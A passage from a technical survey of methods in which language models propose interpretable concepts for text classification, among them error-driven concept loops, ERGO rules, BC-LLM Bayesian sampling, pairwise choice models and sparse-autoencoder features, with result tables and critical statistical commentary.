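| Amazon reviews | 97.2 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 68.4 |
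| Film reviews | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 64.0 |
| Lines of poetry (sentiment) | 80.0 | 62.8 | 82.0 | 60.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 36.8 |
| AG News | 86.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 71.6 |
| Partisan news | 80.4 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 66.8 |
| Citations (purpose) | 72.4 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 51.2 |
| Fake news | 75.5 | 84.2 | 95.0 | 41.9 |
| Patents | 46.4 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 28.2 |

These results are from 2023, and the differences between tasks matter more than the absolute scores. The model nearly matched the best alternative on sentiment but was 14 points behind on patents and 19.5 points behind on fake news.

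Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into independent parts. Food quality doesn't depend on service quality, so the loop can find the two concepts in any order and the predictor can add them up. In fake news, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum of separate concepts can't express that. Poor annotation probably contributed too, because GPT-4's concept values for fake news agreed poorly with people's. Ludan and colleagues' explanation fits patents less well. GPT-4 scored at most 47.4 percent when it classified patents directly, so it may have lacked the information to tell the classes apart.

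One result suggests that the loop can find patterns a task description wouldn't reveal. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The loop produced the concept "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which concerns only the second sentence. Earlier research had shown that the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label in this dataset.

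However, these comparisons are all with other classifiers, so they don't show whether GPT-4 could have written an equally good list in one pass, without seeing any errors.

### Ten concepts at a time

Butler and colleagues made that comparison. They first had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write ten yes-or-no concepts from a task description, the label names and some labelled examples. This was the single-pass list. They then ran 15 rounds of what they call evolution, in which the model received three kinds of feedback on its current list:

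- The errors consisted of misclassified texts and the pairs of classes that the predictor confused most often.
- The activation rates gave the share of texts in each class for which a concept's value was 1.
- The ablation scores gave the change in accuracy when a program removed one concept from the list. The program used them to mark each concept as essential, useful or unnecessary.

The model was prompted to keep the essential concepts and replace the unnecessary ones. A logistic regression was then trained to predict the label from the new list. Its accuracy was measured with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the texts, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been tested. The new list replaced the current one only if its accuracy was higher. Otherwise, it was included in the next prompts as an example of what to avoid, until another list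 replaced the current one.

Each dataset had 500 samples, with a fifth set aside for testing. The table gives the mean accuracy over three such splits and its standard deviation. In the last column, Haiku chose the label directly, without any concepts.

| Dataset | Single pass | Evolved | Haiku alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 81.3 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 1.2 |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions) | 34.7 ± 6.2 | 41.0 ± 1.6 | 38.7 ± 3.7 |
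| HELOC (credit risk) | 65.3 ± 5.7 | 69.0 ± 2.2 | 50.7 ± 1.7 |

The average gain was 2.9 points. With only about 100 test texts per split, an accuracy of 69 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the improvement on HELOC could be chance. The improvement on GoEmotions is larger, but it is about the same size as the single-pass list's variation between splits. The evolved lists gave steadier results on these two datasets, but not on AG News.

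For GoEmotions, the loop dropped a concept about exclamation marks, which occur with several emotions, and added one about concrete threats, which points to anger. According to the paper's text, two of the ten original HELOC concepts were kept, but a chart in its appendix shows seven, so it is less clear how much that list changed.

### Companies filed under "human beings"

Butler and colleagues conclude that feedback helps most when the label names don't reveal the right concepts. The names "sports" and "business" largely do, and Haiku's first list for AG News already covered those topics. The HELOC data consists of credit records turned into text, labeled "at risk" or "not at risk". A reader could guess from those labels that debts matter, but not what cut-off to use. The evolved list includes one, a revolving burden above 40, which roughly means that someone is using more than 40 percent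 of their available credit. Without such cut-offs, Haiku called 77 to 85 percent of the applicants "at risk", when only half were.

*From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case. Its method, ERGO, uses errors to write rules for a language model's prompt, so it produces no concept values or weights, but it learns in a similar way. One of the paper's datasets, TREC, sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Questions about companies, armies and bands belong under "human beings", which is hard to guess from the name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". After seeing this one error, it wrote a rule that companies, organizations, bands and teams count as human beings, and the rule corrected the labels of more than 25 test questions. A concept vocabulary could include "asks about an organization"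 for the same purpose.

A single rule can also fix confusion between many pairs of labels. The CLINC150 dataset sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 types, with separate labels for setting a reminder and asking about one. From one misclassified request, the model generated a rule that separates requests to change something from requests to look it up. The same rule applies to requests about calendar entries.

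Each ERGO prompt includes correctly classified texts as well as errors. According to Cui and colleagues, without the correctly classified texts the model writes rules that are too broad and make correct predictions wrong. For example, a rule that moved every question about a group to "human beings" might also move questions about groups of islands.

Even so, the rules did little or no better than plain examples. ERGO classified 90.0 percent of the TREC questions correctly, compared with 89.3 percent for a prompt containing 20 varied examples, and both methods averaged 85.6 percent over eight datasets. ERGO did four points worse than the example prompt on 20 Newsgroups, a collection with many overlapping topics, where the errors had no common cause that a rule could address. The advantage of written rules is that people can read them and disagree with them.

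### Pairs in the wrong order

Some tasks require a ranking, such as ordering crowdfunding projects by how likely they are to succeed. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) turn ranking errors into written feedback. They measure a ranking by its AUC, so each misranked pair (a negative example scored above a positive one) that a new concept corrects raises the AUC by the same small amount.

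The prompt shows the language model some pairs of projects that the predictor misranked. In the paper's illustration, a project called "Smart Herb Garden" succeeded although the predictor had given it a 35 percent chance, while one that promised a revolutionary concept failed despite a 62 percent chance. The model's task is to propose a concept that separates the two. The prompt also includes pairs that the predictor ranked correctly, with an instruction not to duplicate what the predictor already captures, and a list of the best concepts so far.

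In each round, GPT-5.4 proposes about 90 concepts, each with a description and three to ten possible values. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, fills in the values, and a program selects up to ten concepts from all those proposed so far. The predictor combines many decision trees and also uses ordinary data such as a project's country and funding goal, so this is not a concept bottleneck model. The concepts are still readable. For crowdfunding, the most influential concept was how specific the main noun in the project's title is, a distinction that fits the herb garden pair well.

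Barlier and Skrlj compared this loop with one that used the same models, number of proposals and memory of past concepts, but did not show the language model its errors. The table shows how much each loop raised the AUC after 15 rounds, and when the loop with feedback passed the other's final result.

| Task | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Overtook in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which crowdfunding projects succeed | 0.0225 | 0.0212 | 4 |
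| Which book reviews readers find helpful | 0.0731 | 0.0679 | 3 |
| Which programming questions are of high quality | 0.0761 | 0.0752 | 9 |

The abstract describes discovery as up to three times faster, while the main text uses the figure of five. Dividing 15 by the number of rounds needed with feedback gives speed-ups of 3.8, 5 and 1.7. All of these may be too high, because the loop without feedback could have come close to its final result long before round 15, and the fair comparison would then be with that earlier round. The final gains are also similar, so feedback seems to have saved rounds more than it improved the concepts.

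### Errors, scores and second attempts

If a loop without feedback performs almost as well as one with it, some of the benefit must come from making many proposals and keeping the best. Liu, Yu and He (2024) offer more evidence for this in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. They asked GPT-4o for hypotheses, each a rule for deciding whether an example belongs to a class, such as truthful hotel reviews or funny Reddit posts. They measured how accurately each hypothesis classified new examples, averaging over five tasks, three of which used only text.

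Showing the language model its misclassified examples did not improve the accuracy of its hypotheses on average. A method that wrote new hypotheses from those examples reached 63.0 percent, while a version that used only scores, without examples, reached 63.8 percent. Hypotheses written in one pass, also without examples, were 62.1 percent accurate on average. That figure rose to 66.8 percent, still without examples, when GPT-4o could see how accurate its earlier hypotheses had been and try again.

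Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior knowledge, which dominated what it wrote and was hard to override even when they swapped the labels. The subjects were familiar, so GPT-4o may have had little to learn from the examples. That would fit the results for AG News, where Haiku's first list was also hard to improve. TREC differs because its labelling convention contradicts what a model would expect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, did learn the convention from an error.

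The examples a model sees when it first proposes concepts may matter more than later feedback. *AutoQual* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) predicts how useful readers will find a review. A language model first proposes concepts from the viewpoints of different people, such as a critical customer or a product manager. It then compares good reviews with bad ones and proposes more. After a program has selected ten concepts, the model sees how informative each was and suggests further candidates. The rank correlation between predicted and actual usefulness averaged about 0.66 over five kinds of reviews. Removing the later feedback lowered the correlation by 0.017, removing the viewpoints by 0.034, and removing the comparison by 0.054.

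*From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback on the task of classifying customer-service conversations by what the customer wanted. The initial list of eight concepts had a loss of 1.63 on 30 conversations set aside for development (lower is better). Given examples of errors, the language model wrote a list of ten concepts with a loss of 0.72. When it also received numerical summaries, including how useful each concept had been, the loss was 0.76.

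The drop from 1.63 is large, though two extra concepts may account for part of it. The small difference between the two kinds of feedback means little, because the loss changed from 0.76 to 0.63 when Wang had the language model fill in the values for the second list again, with the same concepts. Butler and colleagues' activation rates and ablation scores may therefore be worth including, but nobody has shown that they help much more than the errors alone.

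### Lucky concepts

A prompt has room for only a small share of the errors. The crowdfunding data has 80,000 projects, about 40 percent of them successful, which makes roughly 1.5 billion pairs of a success and a failure. Before any concepts were added, the predictor had an AUC of 0.744, so it would misrank about 390 million of those pairs. In the Text Bottleneck Model, the limit on prompt length could force the program to drop or shorten some of its 20 texts. Feng and colleagues consider concepts proposed from so few observations far from optimal, and their Bayesian search is partly a response to this problem. Newer models accept longer prompts, and a larger sample may help. When Cui and colleagues showed the model 50 texts per round instead of 20, accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

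Small validation sets can also let in concepts that help only by luck. Suppose a useless concept changes the prediction for 10 of 100 validation texts, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or create one. Accuracy rises by more than three points if at least seven of the ten changes are corrections, which happens about 17 percent of the time. A loop that accepts any gain above three points would add about five of 30 such concepts. With 1,000 validation texts and 100 changed predictions, the chance of such a gain falls to about one in a thousand.

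This calculation understates the risk for the Text Bottleneck Model, because its 100 validation texts come from the training set. The predictor's weights were already fitted to those texts, so even a useless concept will tend to look helpful. When Ludan and colleagues reduced the training set to 50 restaurant reviews, test performance improved until there were about five concepts, then got worse as more were added. One of the three runs added "Menu Misrepresentation", which none of the five runs with 250 reviews had produced. They note that the weights also become unreliable with so few texts, so the concepts may not be the only cause of the decline.

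Methods that optimize prompts have the same weakness. Cui and colleagues found that DSPy, a popular tool that scores prompts on 35 texts at a time, overestimated test accuracy by up to 14 points. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimization methods 72 times on Claude Haiku, and 49 percent of the runs scored lower than the model did without optimization. On one of the four tasks, though, all six methods helped.

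Extra rounds of revision usually add little, and they make it more likely that the chosen list scored well by chance. On GoEmotions, the first successful revision by Butler and colleagues raised cross-validation accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and then progress nearly stopped. The gain on the test texts was only 6.3 points, perhaps because the loop had picked a list that happened to suit the texts it was scored on. ERGO made 80 percent of its improvement within three rounds on the two datasets where it learned fastest. Butler and colleagues recommend five to ten rounds. Ten rounds with 500 texts take about 5,010 calls to the language model, compared with 501 for a single-pass list.

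Using more validation texts would not exclude leaky concepts. In the five runs with 250 restaurant reviews, the mean squared error of the predicted star ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two most accurate models both contained concepts that restate the rating, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality".

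## How can statistics correct a language model's poor proposals?

The Text Bottleneck Model never removes a concept that it accepted by luck. Feng and colleagues designed BC-LLM (Bayesian concept bottleneck models with LLM priors) on the assumption that many of the language model's proposals will be poor. The method compares each new concept with one already in the vocabulary to decide which to keep, using texts that played no part in generating the proposal. It can also replace an accepted concept later.

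### Probabilities for whole lists

A language model that has seen no reviews will still name the food more often than the parking when someone asks what makes a guest return. BC-LLM treats such tendencies as a prior, which gives each set C of K concepts a probability p(C) before anyone looks at the labels. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of the set in light of the labels:

p(C | y, X) ∝ p(y | C, X) · p(C)

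X stands for the texts and y for their labels. The term p(y | C, X) is the probability that a logistic regression on the set's concept values assigns to the actual labels, averaged over the regression's possible weights. The averaging keeps a set from scoring well just because one choice of weights happens to fit.

A posterior can also represent uncertainty about which concept to use. If "mentions slow service" and "complains about the wait" predict equally well, the probability can be split between sets that contain one and sets that contain the other. An ordinary selection method picks one without showing that the other predicts equally well.

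Nobody can compute this probability for every set. A pool of 1,000 concepts contains about 8 trillion sets of five, and the real pool is unlimited because any concept has endless variants. BC-LLM therefore samples sets by moving from one to the next, changing at most one concept at a time. It follows a rule meant to make it visit each set roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. This method is called Metropolis-within-Gibbs sampling.

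### One round

Suppose the current vocabulary is "praises the food", "mentions slow service" and "mentions the price". A round that tries to replace the price concept goes as follows:

1. The program sets "mentions the price" aside and keeps the other two concepts.
2. It draws a random half of the labelled reviews. A language model has already reduced every review to short phrases, such as "friendly waiter". The program finds the phrases that best predict the labels in this half beyond what the two remaining concepts predict.
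3. The language model receives the list of phrases and writes about ten candidates as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the review praise the staff?" It also states how probable it thinks each one is.
4. The language model answers all ten questions for each review in a single prompt.
5. The program scores the candidates on the other half of the reviews, picks one at random with better candidates more likely, and decides whether it replaces "mentions the price".

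The next round repeats this for another position in the list, with a new random split. The phrases let the language model use hundreds of reviews at once, but they can leave out information. If no phrase records that a review is sarcastic, the language model is unlikely to propose a concept for sarcasm.

### Why half the data?

The general rule for accepting a new set C′ in place of the current set C is

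α = min{1, [p(C′ | y, X) · q(C)] / [p(C | y, X) · q(C′)]}

where α is the probability of accepting and q is the probability that the language model proposes a set's concept for the open position. Dividing by q(C′) stops a concept from winning just because the language model proposes it often.

If the language model sees no data, q follows the prior, so the prior cancels and the ratio compares how well the two sets predict all the labels. This test is sound but slow, because most proposals will be irrelevant. If one proposal in 50 is useful, finding one takes 50 attempts on average, and each attempt needs new concept values for every text.

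If the language model is given all the data and weighs it perfectly, its proposal distribution q equals the posterior, so the terms in the acceptance ratio cancel and the acceptance probability α is always 1. A real language model doesn't weigh data perfectly, but if it were given all the data, the program would still accept whatever it proposed, because no labels would remain to test the proposal.

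Showing it half the data avoids both problems. With S for the half behind the proposal and H for the held-out half, the rule becomes

α = min{1, p(y_H | y_S, C′) / p(y_H | y_S, C)}

Suppose the current set has a log-likelihood of −42 on the held-out labels and the new one has −40. The ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, so the program always accepts the new set. If the current set has −40 and the new one has −42, the ratio is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the program accepts the worse set about 14 percent of the time.

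Accepting a worse set keeps the search from getting stuck and makes the sample reflect uncertainty about which set is better. If these were the only two sets, every split gave the same figures and the language model proposed both equally often, the search would spend about 88 percent of its time on the better set. With 100 held-out texts, log-likelihoods of −40 and −42 correspond to typical probabilities of 0.67 and 0.66 for the correct label, so the data barely favour either set. With 1,000 texts and the same averages, the log-likelihoods would differ by 20, and the program would accept the worse set about twice in a billion attempts.

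### What the theorem promises

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of labelled texts grows, the share of time that an endless search spends on the best set approaches 1. The best set is the one that predicts new labels best when it has its ideal weights. The language model's beliefs needn't be accurate or even consistent, but the proof has other conditions:

- The texts are independent draws from the same source, the label is yes or no, and the weights have a normal prior.
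- One set is better than all others by a fixed margin.
- Whichever concepts remain after one is dropped, the most useful addition belongs to the best set, and the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability η.
- The number of concepts that the language model might propose grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of texts.
- The ideal weights stay within fixed limits, and no concept in a set nearly duplicates the others.

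Synonyms break these conditions. In the earlier example, "praises the food" and "calls the food tasty" hold for the same reviews, so swapping one for the other doesn't change how well a set performs. Broad concepts can also break the conditions. "Praises something about the visit" may be the most useful single addition to a weak list even if the best list has separate concepts for food and staff. The search may still work well in both cases, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

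For a finite dataset, the theorem doesn't specify how many texts or rounds are enough. The proof relies on the chance of reaching the best set in one pass through all K positions being at least η^K. If the language model proposes the right concept one time in ten and there are four positions, this bound is 1 in 10,000 per pass, and the experiments used about five passes. This is a worst case, and the lists of phrases should make good proposals much more common. But the evidence that five passes give good results comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

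### Five planted questions

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues made up an outcome for real hospital notes. It depended on five questions: whether the note mentions alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired. Smoking lowered the chance of the outcome and the other four raised it. They told GPT-4o-mini only to look for concepts that predict some outcome Y, so it couldn't guess the concepts from medical knowledge.

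BC-LLM built lists of six concepts from 100 to 800 notes. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome for 500 other patients as well as a model that was given the true questions. It also recovered more of the true concepts than a single-pass list or an error-driven loop did. A concept counted as a match if its values had a correlation above 0.5 with those of a true one. This rule was fairly generous, and a question about the patient's smoking history could stand in for one about current smoking. Even with 800 notes, the sampled sets contained several versions of the smoking question, which is reasonable when the data aren't enough to distinguish them.

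The second clinical test used a real outcome, whether heart-failure patients were readmitted. A hospital already had a model that predicted this from lab results and similar records, with an AUC of 0.60. The researchers added four concepts from the discharge notes, using 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Single-pass list | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
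| Error-driven loop | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The intervals overlap so much that BC-LLM's lead over the other concept methods could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when four clinicians rated about 25 features for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's features averaged more than 2.1. After learning the sources, the clinicians said that some of the concepts, such as substance dependence, matter medically but rarely appear in the hospital's tables. Other concepts pointed to steps the hospital could take, such as making sure that follow-up appointments are scheduled.

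BC-LLM also reports how often each concept appeared in the sampled sets. "History of drug use" appeared in 76 percent, "complex medical history" in 59 percent and "substance dependence" in 6 percent. All the published shares match fractions of 17, which suggests that they come from only 17 sampled sets. Neighbouring sets differ by at most one concept, so the 17 are far from independent. The 76 percent is therefore better read as "often" than as a measured probability.

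The final prediction is an average over the sampled concept sets, which helps accuracy but makes the explanation longer. For example, each set in the readmission model has four concepts, but the published summary lists ten.

### The brain bleed

Testing on held-out texts can expose a concept that scored well by chance, but not one that leaks the label. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a case of such leakage in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*. Their system, HACHI, also repeatedly proposes concepts and tests them on separate data, but it always takes the best-scoring candidate. After each full search, clinicians and data scientists review the model and change the instructions or the data.

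One task was to predict which children with head injuries had a traumatic brain injury, to help doctors decide who needs a CT scan. The first five-concept model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover from the scan. But many of the children had come from another hospital already diagnosed. The team removed these cases, and the next model's AUC was 0.90.

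That model gave a positive weight to a normal score on a coma scale, which implied that being fully alert raised the risk. The team then required each weight to have the sign that the language model had assigned on medical grounds. This rule is sensible when medical knowledge is reliable, but it could exclude a real pattern that contradicts expectations, such as the negative effect of smoking on the made-up outcome.

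The third model had an AUC of 0.93 at one hospital campus but only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. When the team gave both campuses equal weight, the lower AUC rose to 0.80. The overall AUC was then 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a model built from a single round of brainstorming. The gain in accuracy was small compared with the faults that the reviewers found, none of which had shown up in the loop's own score.

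### How do these two letters differ?

BC-LLM needs labels to test a proposal. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, apply statistics to the language model's own descriptions of the texts, so their method can find features without any labels. (They use "feature" for a named property with a score, which in this case is a concept with continuous values.)

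The main test used 200 job application letters. GPT-5.4 mini compared 4,000 pairs of letters, with each letter appearing in 40 pairs. For each pair, it described in its own words how the letters differed and which one showed more of each quality. GPT-5.4 then grouped the different wordings into shared features. Each pair received one of three verdicts on each feature: the first letter is stronger, the second is stronger, or GPT-5.4 mini didn't mention the feature.

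A statistical choice model turns these verdicts into a score for each letter on each feature. Let Δ be the first letter's true score minus the second's. The model has two equations:

p(the judge mentions the feature) = sigmoid(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

p(the judge calls the first letter stronger, if it mentions the feature) = sigmoid(Δ + β)

The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the gap, whichever letter is ahead. So in the first equation, a judge is more likely to mention a feature when the letters differ more on it, and γ accounts for features the judge tends to mention or ignore regardless of the gap. In the second equation, the letter with the higher score usually wins, but β can shift the verdict toward the letter in the first or second position.

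For Python experience, the fitted γ was −2.05. The judge mentions Python experience about 20 percent of the time when two letters are equal on it, and 49 percent of the time when the first letter is ahead by 2. With that lead and β at 0, a judge that mentions Python experience favours the first letter 88 percent of the time. The judge therefore has a 43 percent chance of calling the first letter stronger, a 6 percent chance of calling the second stronger, and a 51 percent chance of not mentioning Python experience.

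A missing mention therefore counts as weak evidence that two letters are similar. On comparisons left out of the fitting, the model's squared error in predicting mentions was only 7 percent lower than that of a baseline based on how often the judge mentions each feature. Its error in predicting the stronger letter was about 55 percent lower than the baseline's.

### Who comes first

If β is 0.5, the judge picks the first of two equally good letters 62 percent of the time. The choice model can separate this bias from the quality of the letters because the order is random. Each letter comes first in about half its comparisons, so the bias helps it about as often as it hurts it.

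There was almost nothing to correct in this test, since the estimate of β was 0.005. The bias varied between features, but estimating it separately for each one changed the scores by a median of only 1 percent of their spread. Arnaudo and colleagues found a much larger bias when they used a related model to study how four language models grade school essays. The absolute value of β reached 2.6, enough to favour one position 93 percent of the time when two essays are equal.

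The choice model also shows which features to discard. Arnaudo and colleagues kept a feature if at least 75 percent of the spread in its scores reflected real differences instead of estimation error, and if the comparisons determined its scores precisely enough. This left 21 of 32 features. They kept "Employer prestige", which came up in only 7 percent of the comparisons, but dropped "Narrative framing and tone", which came up in 16 percent, because the verdicts on it were too inconsistent to rank the letters.

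### Sixteen planted properties

A program had assembled the letters from templates and planted properties in them, such as three, five or seven years of experience, a more or less selective university, and the presence or absence of Python skills. The methods were meant to find sixteen of these properties, which were nearly independent of one another.

Arnaudo and colleagues distinguish between a feature that tracks a planted property and one that is about it. A feature tracks a property if its scores correlate with the property at above 0.4 in either direction. It is about the property if the text embeddings of their names are similar enough to pass a cutoff that only 5 percent of unrelated pairs of names exceed. A feature called "prestige" whose scores follow years of experience would track experience without being about it. It could help a predictor, but explaining the predictions by prestige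 would be wrong.

In the table, a feature measures one property if it tracks that property and has little correlation with the rest.

| Method | Cost | Properties tracked | Tracked under a matching name | Features that measure one property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons and choice model | $3.45 | 16 | 16 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4 lists features after reading all the letters | $0.26 | 13 | 13 | 13 of 21 |
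| The same list, with 20 scores averaged | $3.42 | 13 | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Pooled lists from 27 samples of 40 letters | $2.35 | 12 | 11 | 11 of 23 |
| The 21 pairwise features, with averaged language-model scores | $6.54 | 16 | 16 | 14 of 21 |

Direct prompting produced no feature for the university's selectivity, the employer's prestige or the number of programming languages, and extra scoring couldn't add them. Each appears in a letter only as a name or a digit, which is easy to miss among 200 letters but easy to notice when an MIT graduate's letter is next to a Central Michigan University graduate's.

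The last row suggests that most of the benefit came from the comparisons, not the choice model. With the same 21 features, averaged scores from a language model also tracked all 16 properties, with a slightly higher average correlation (0.868 against 0.850). The choice model's scores separated the properties better and cost about half as much. The choice model also provided the filter, which removed 11 features without losing any property.

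The perfect score comes from a single run. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled the comparisons and grouped the wordings again, the method usually tracked 14 or 15 properties. Across resampled sets of letters, it still tracked an average of 14 percentage points more of the properties than direct prompting did, with an interval from 1 to 25. Real letters would probably be harder, because applicants from selective universities often have prestigious employers too, and a judge's comparisons may not separate the two.

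### Replies that changed a mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view. Arnaudo and colleagues compared 300 exchanges, each a post with one reply, in 6,000 pairs. The judge used 17,724 different phrases to describe the differences. Grouping the common phrases and dropping those about the original post left 29 features of replies. Of these, 16 passed the reliability filter.

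The researchers then had GPT-5.4 mini rate each reply from 0 to 10 on each feature. They trained a logistic regression on 400 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't, and tested how well it identified the successful reply in 800 other pairs.

| Basis for the prediction | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that Chenhao Tan and colleagues designed by hand in 2016 | 3,205 | 63.8% |
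| All pairwise features | 29 | 62.6% |
| Reliable pairwise features | 16 | 62.1% |
| Text embedding | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Language model's list, written without data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Language model's list, written after reading 752 pairs | 42 | 59.9% |
| Number of words | 1 | 59.3% |
| Language model judges the replies directly | none | 56.9% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so the 16 reliable pairwise features did no better than 16 that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any replies. The pairwise features were less repetitive, though. By one measure, their scores contained six to eight independent dimensions, depending on the scoring method, compared with about four for the list written without data. A reader therefore learns more from the pairwise list, even if it does little to improve prediction.

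Successful replies scored higher than their unsuccessful partners on "concrete illustration" in 60 percent of the pairs. The figure was the same for "qualified rebuttal", which means limiting a claim or admitting exceptions. For "confrontational tone" it was 48.5 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance. Nineteen of the 29 features differed reliably between the two groups, and successful replies scored higher on all 19. Length may explain some of this, because longer replies succeed more often and have more room for examples, exceptions and evidence.

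### Testing with labels or with comparisons

BC-LLM checks whether a concept helps predict the labels, so it can discard a clear and consistent concept that is unrelated to the task. The choice model instead checks whether a judge's comparisons fit a stable ranking of the texts. "Mentions the price" could pass that test without helping to predict whether a guest returns.

| | BC-LLM | Pairwise choice model |
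|---|---|---|
| Labels | Needed to find concepts | Needed only for later predictions |
| Main assumption | The language model sometimes proposes the right concept | The judge mentions large differences more often and usually favours the right text |
| Main calls for 1,000 texts | 20,000 (four concepts, five passes) | 20,000 (40 comparisons per text) |
| What the theorem covers | Finding the best set, with unlimited data and rounds | Estimating the scores on one feature |

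The theorem for the choice model shows that the fitting problem has a solution whose error in every score shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n) as the number of texts, n, grows. It assumes that the judge behaves as the two equations describe and that every pair of texts is compared at least once. For 200 letters, that would take 19,900 comparisons, about five times as many as Arnaudo and colleagues made. The theorem also takes the feature as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will notice every important difference or that the grouping step will name those differences well.

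Feng and colleagues present BC-LLM as needing far fewer calls than asking about hundreds or thousands of concepts from a fixed pool. Part of the saving comes from batching. Twenty rounds with ten candidates each put 200 questions to each text in 20 calls, and a fixed pool of 200 concepts, asked ten at a time, would take the same number. Unlike a fixed pool, BC-LLM chooses its later questions based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. It needs more calls as the list of concepts grows, so a list of ten would take 50 calls per text. With pairwise comparisons, the number of comparisons stays the same however many features the judge mentions.

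For new texts, however, BC-LLM needs fewer calls, because its questions are already fixed and one call can answer them all. Arnaudo and colleagues used 16 calls to place a new reply on the pairwise scale, comparing it with a different reply each time. On ChangeMyView, with all 29 features, the pairwise scale was no more accurate than simple ratings from 0 to 10 (61.4 percent against 62.6 percent).

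## Can concepts be found in the data first and named afterwards?

BC-LLM and the pairwise choice model can test a property only after a language model has put it into words. A sparse autoencoder reverses this order. This small neural network finds recurring patterns in text embeddings, and a language model then names the useful ones. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list some of the patterns that one autoencoder found in speeches from the US Congress, including the national debt, North Dakota, and people called Katie or Kathryn. Few people would put those names on a list of concepts for political speech.

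### Rebuilding a text from a few features

Movva and colleagues call their method HypotheSAEs. It starts with an ordinary text embedding of 1,536 numbers, e, and passes it through two steps:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns the embedding into one number for each of M features. TopK keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative numbers that remain. The result, z, holds the activations of the features. In the decoder, W_dec, each feature has its own list of 1,536 numbers, which is its direction in the embedding space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get ê, an approximation of the original embedding. The b terms are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared distance between the original and the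 approximation:

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, k is 1, and the constants are zero. The embedding (0.9, 0.1) produces activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.62. TopK keeps only the 0.9, the decoder returns (0.9, 0), and the loss is 0.01.

As in this example, the dictionary can have more features than the embedding has numbers. On the Congress data, Movva and colleagues used 4,096 features and allowed at most 32 to be active for any one text. Because so few features can be active at once, it is efficient for each to represent something that many texts share. People can name many of the resulting features, although the loss doesn't require features to be nameable.

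Some features may never reach the top k during training. Movva and colleagues add a second loss term that trains these "dead" features on the error left by the active ones. Neither term uses the labels, but the labels still affect the dictionary a little, because the researchers chose M and k by how well the features predicted the label on validation texts.

### From features to names

HypotheSAEs has three stages:

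1. **Learn features.** The autoencoder trains on the embeddings of all the texts.
2. **Keep the predictive ones.** The lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, predicts the label from the activations. A program adjusts it until exactly the desired number of features remains, usually 20.
3. **Name them.** For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes a property that the first ten have and the others lack.

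By default, the strong examples come from the top tenth of the texts that activate the feature, and the weak examples come from the bottom tenth. Comparing the strongest examples with random texts instead of weak examples produced narrower names. These names missed more of the texts that activated the feature but wrongly matched fewer others, so the overall scores were about the same.

The range of examples also affects how specific a name is. On Wikipedia articles, drawing examples from the top tenth could produce a name such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responded to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues therefore drew from the top fifth for Wikipedia and the top half for congressional bills. They acknowledge that this is a judgment call, since the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to know.

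GPT-4o writes three candidate names for each feature. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then decides whether each name fits each of 100 strongly activating texts (the positives) and 100 weakly activating ones (the negatives). The name with the highest F1 wins:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a name fits 80 of the 100 positives and 20 of the 100 negatives, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. A name that fits all 200 texts, such as "is a restaurant review", has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, even though it gives no information about the feature.

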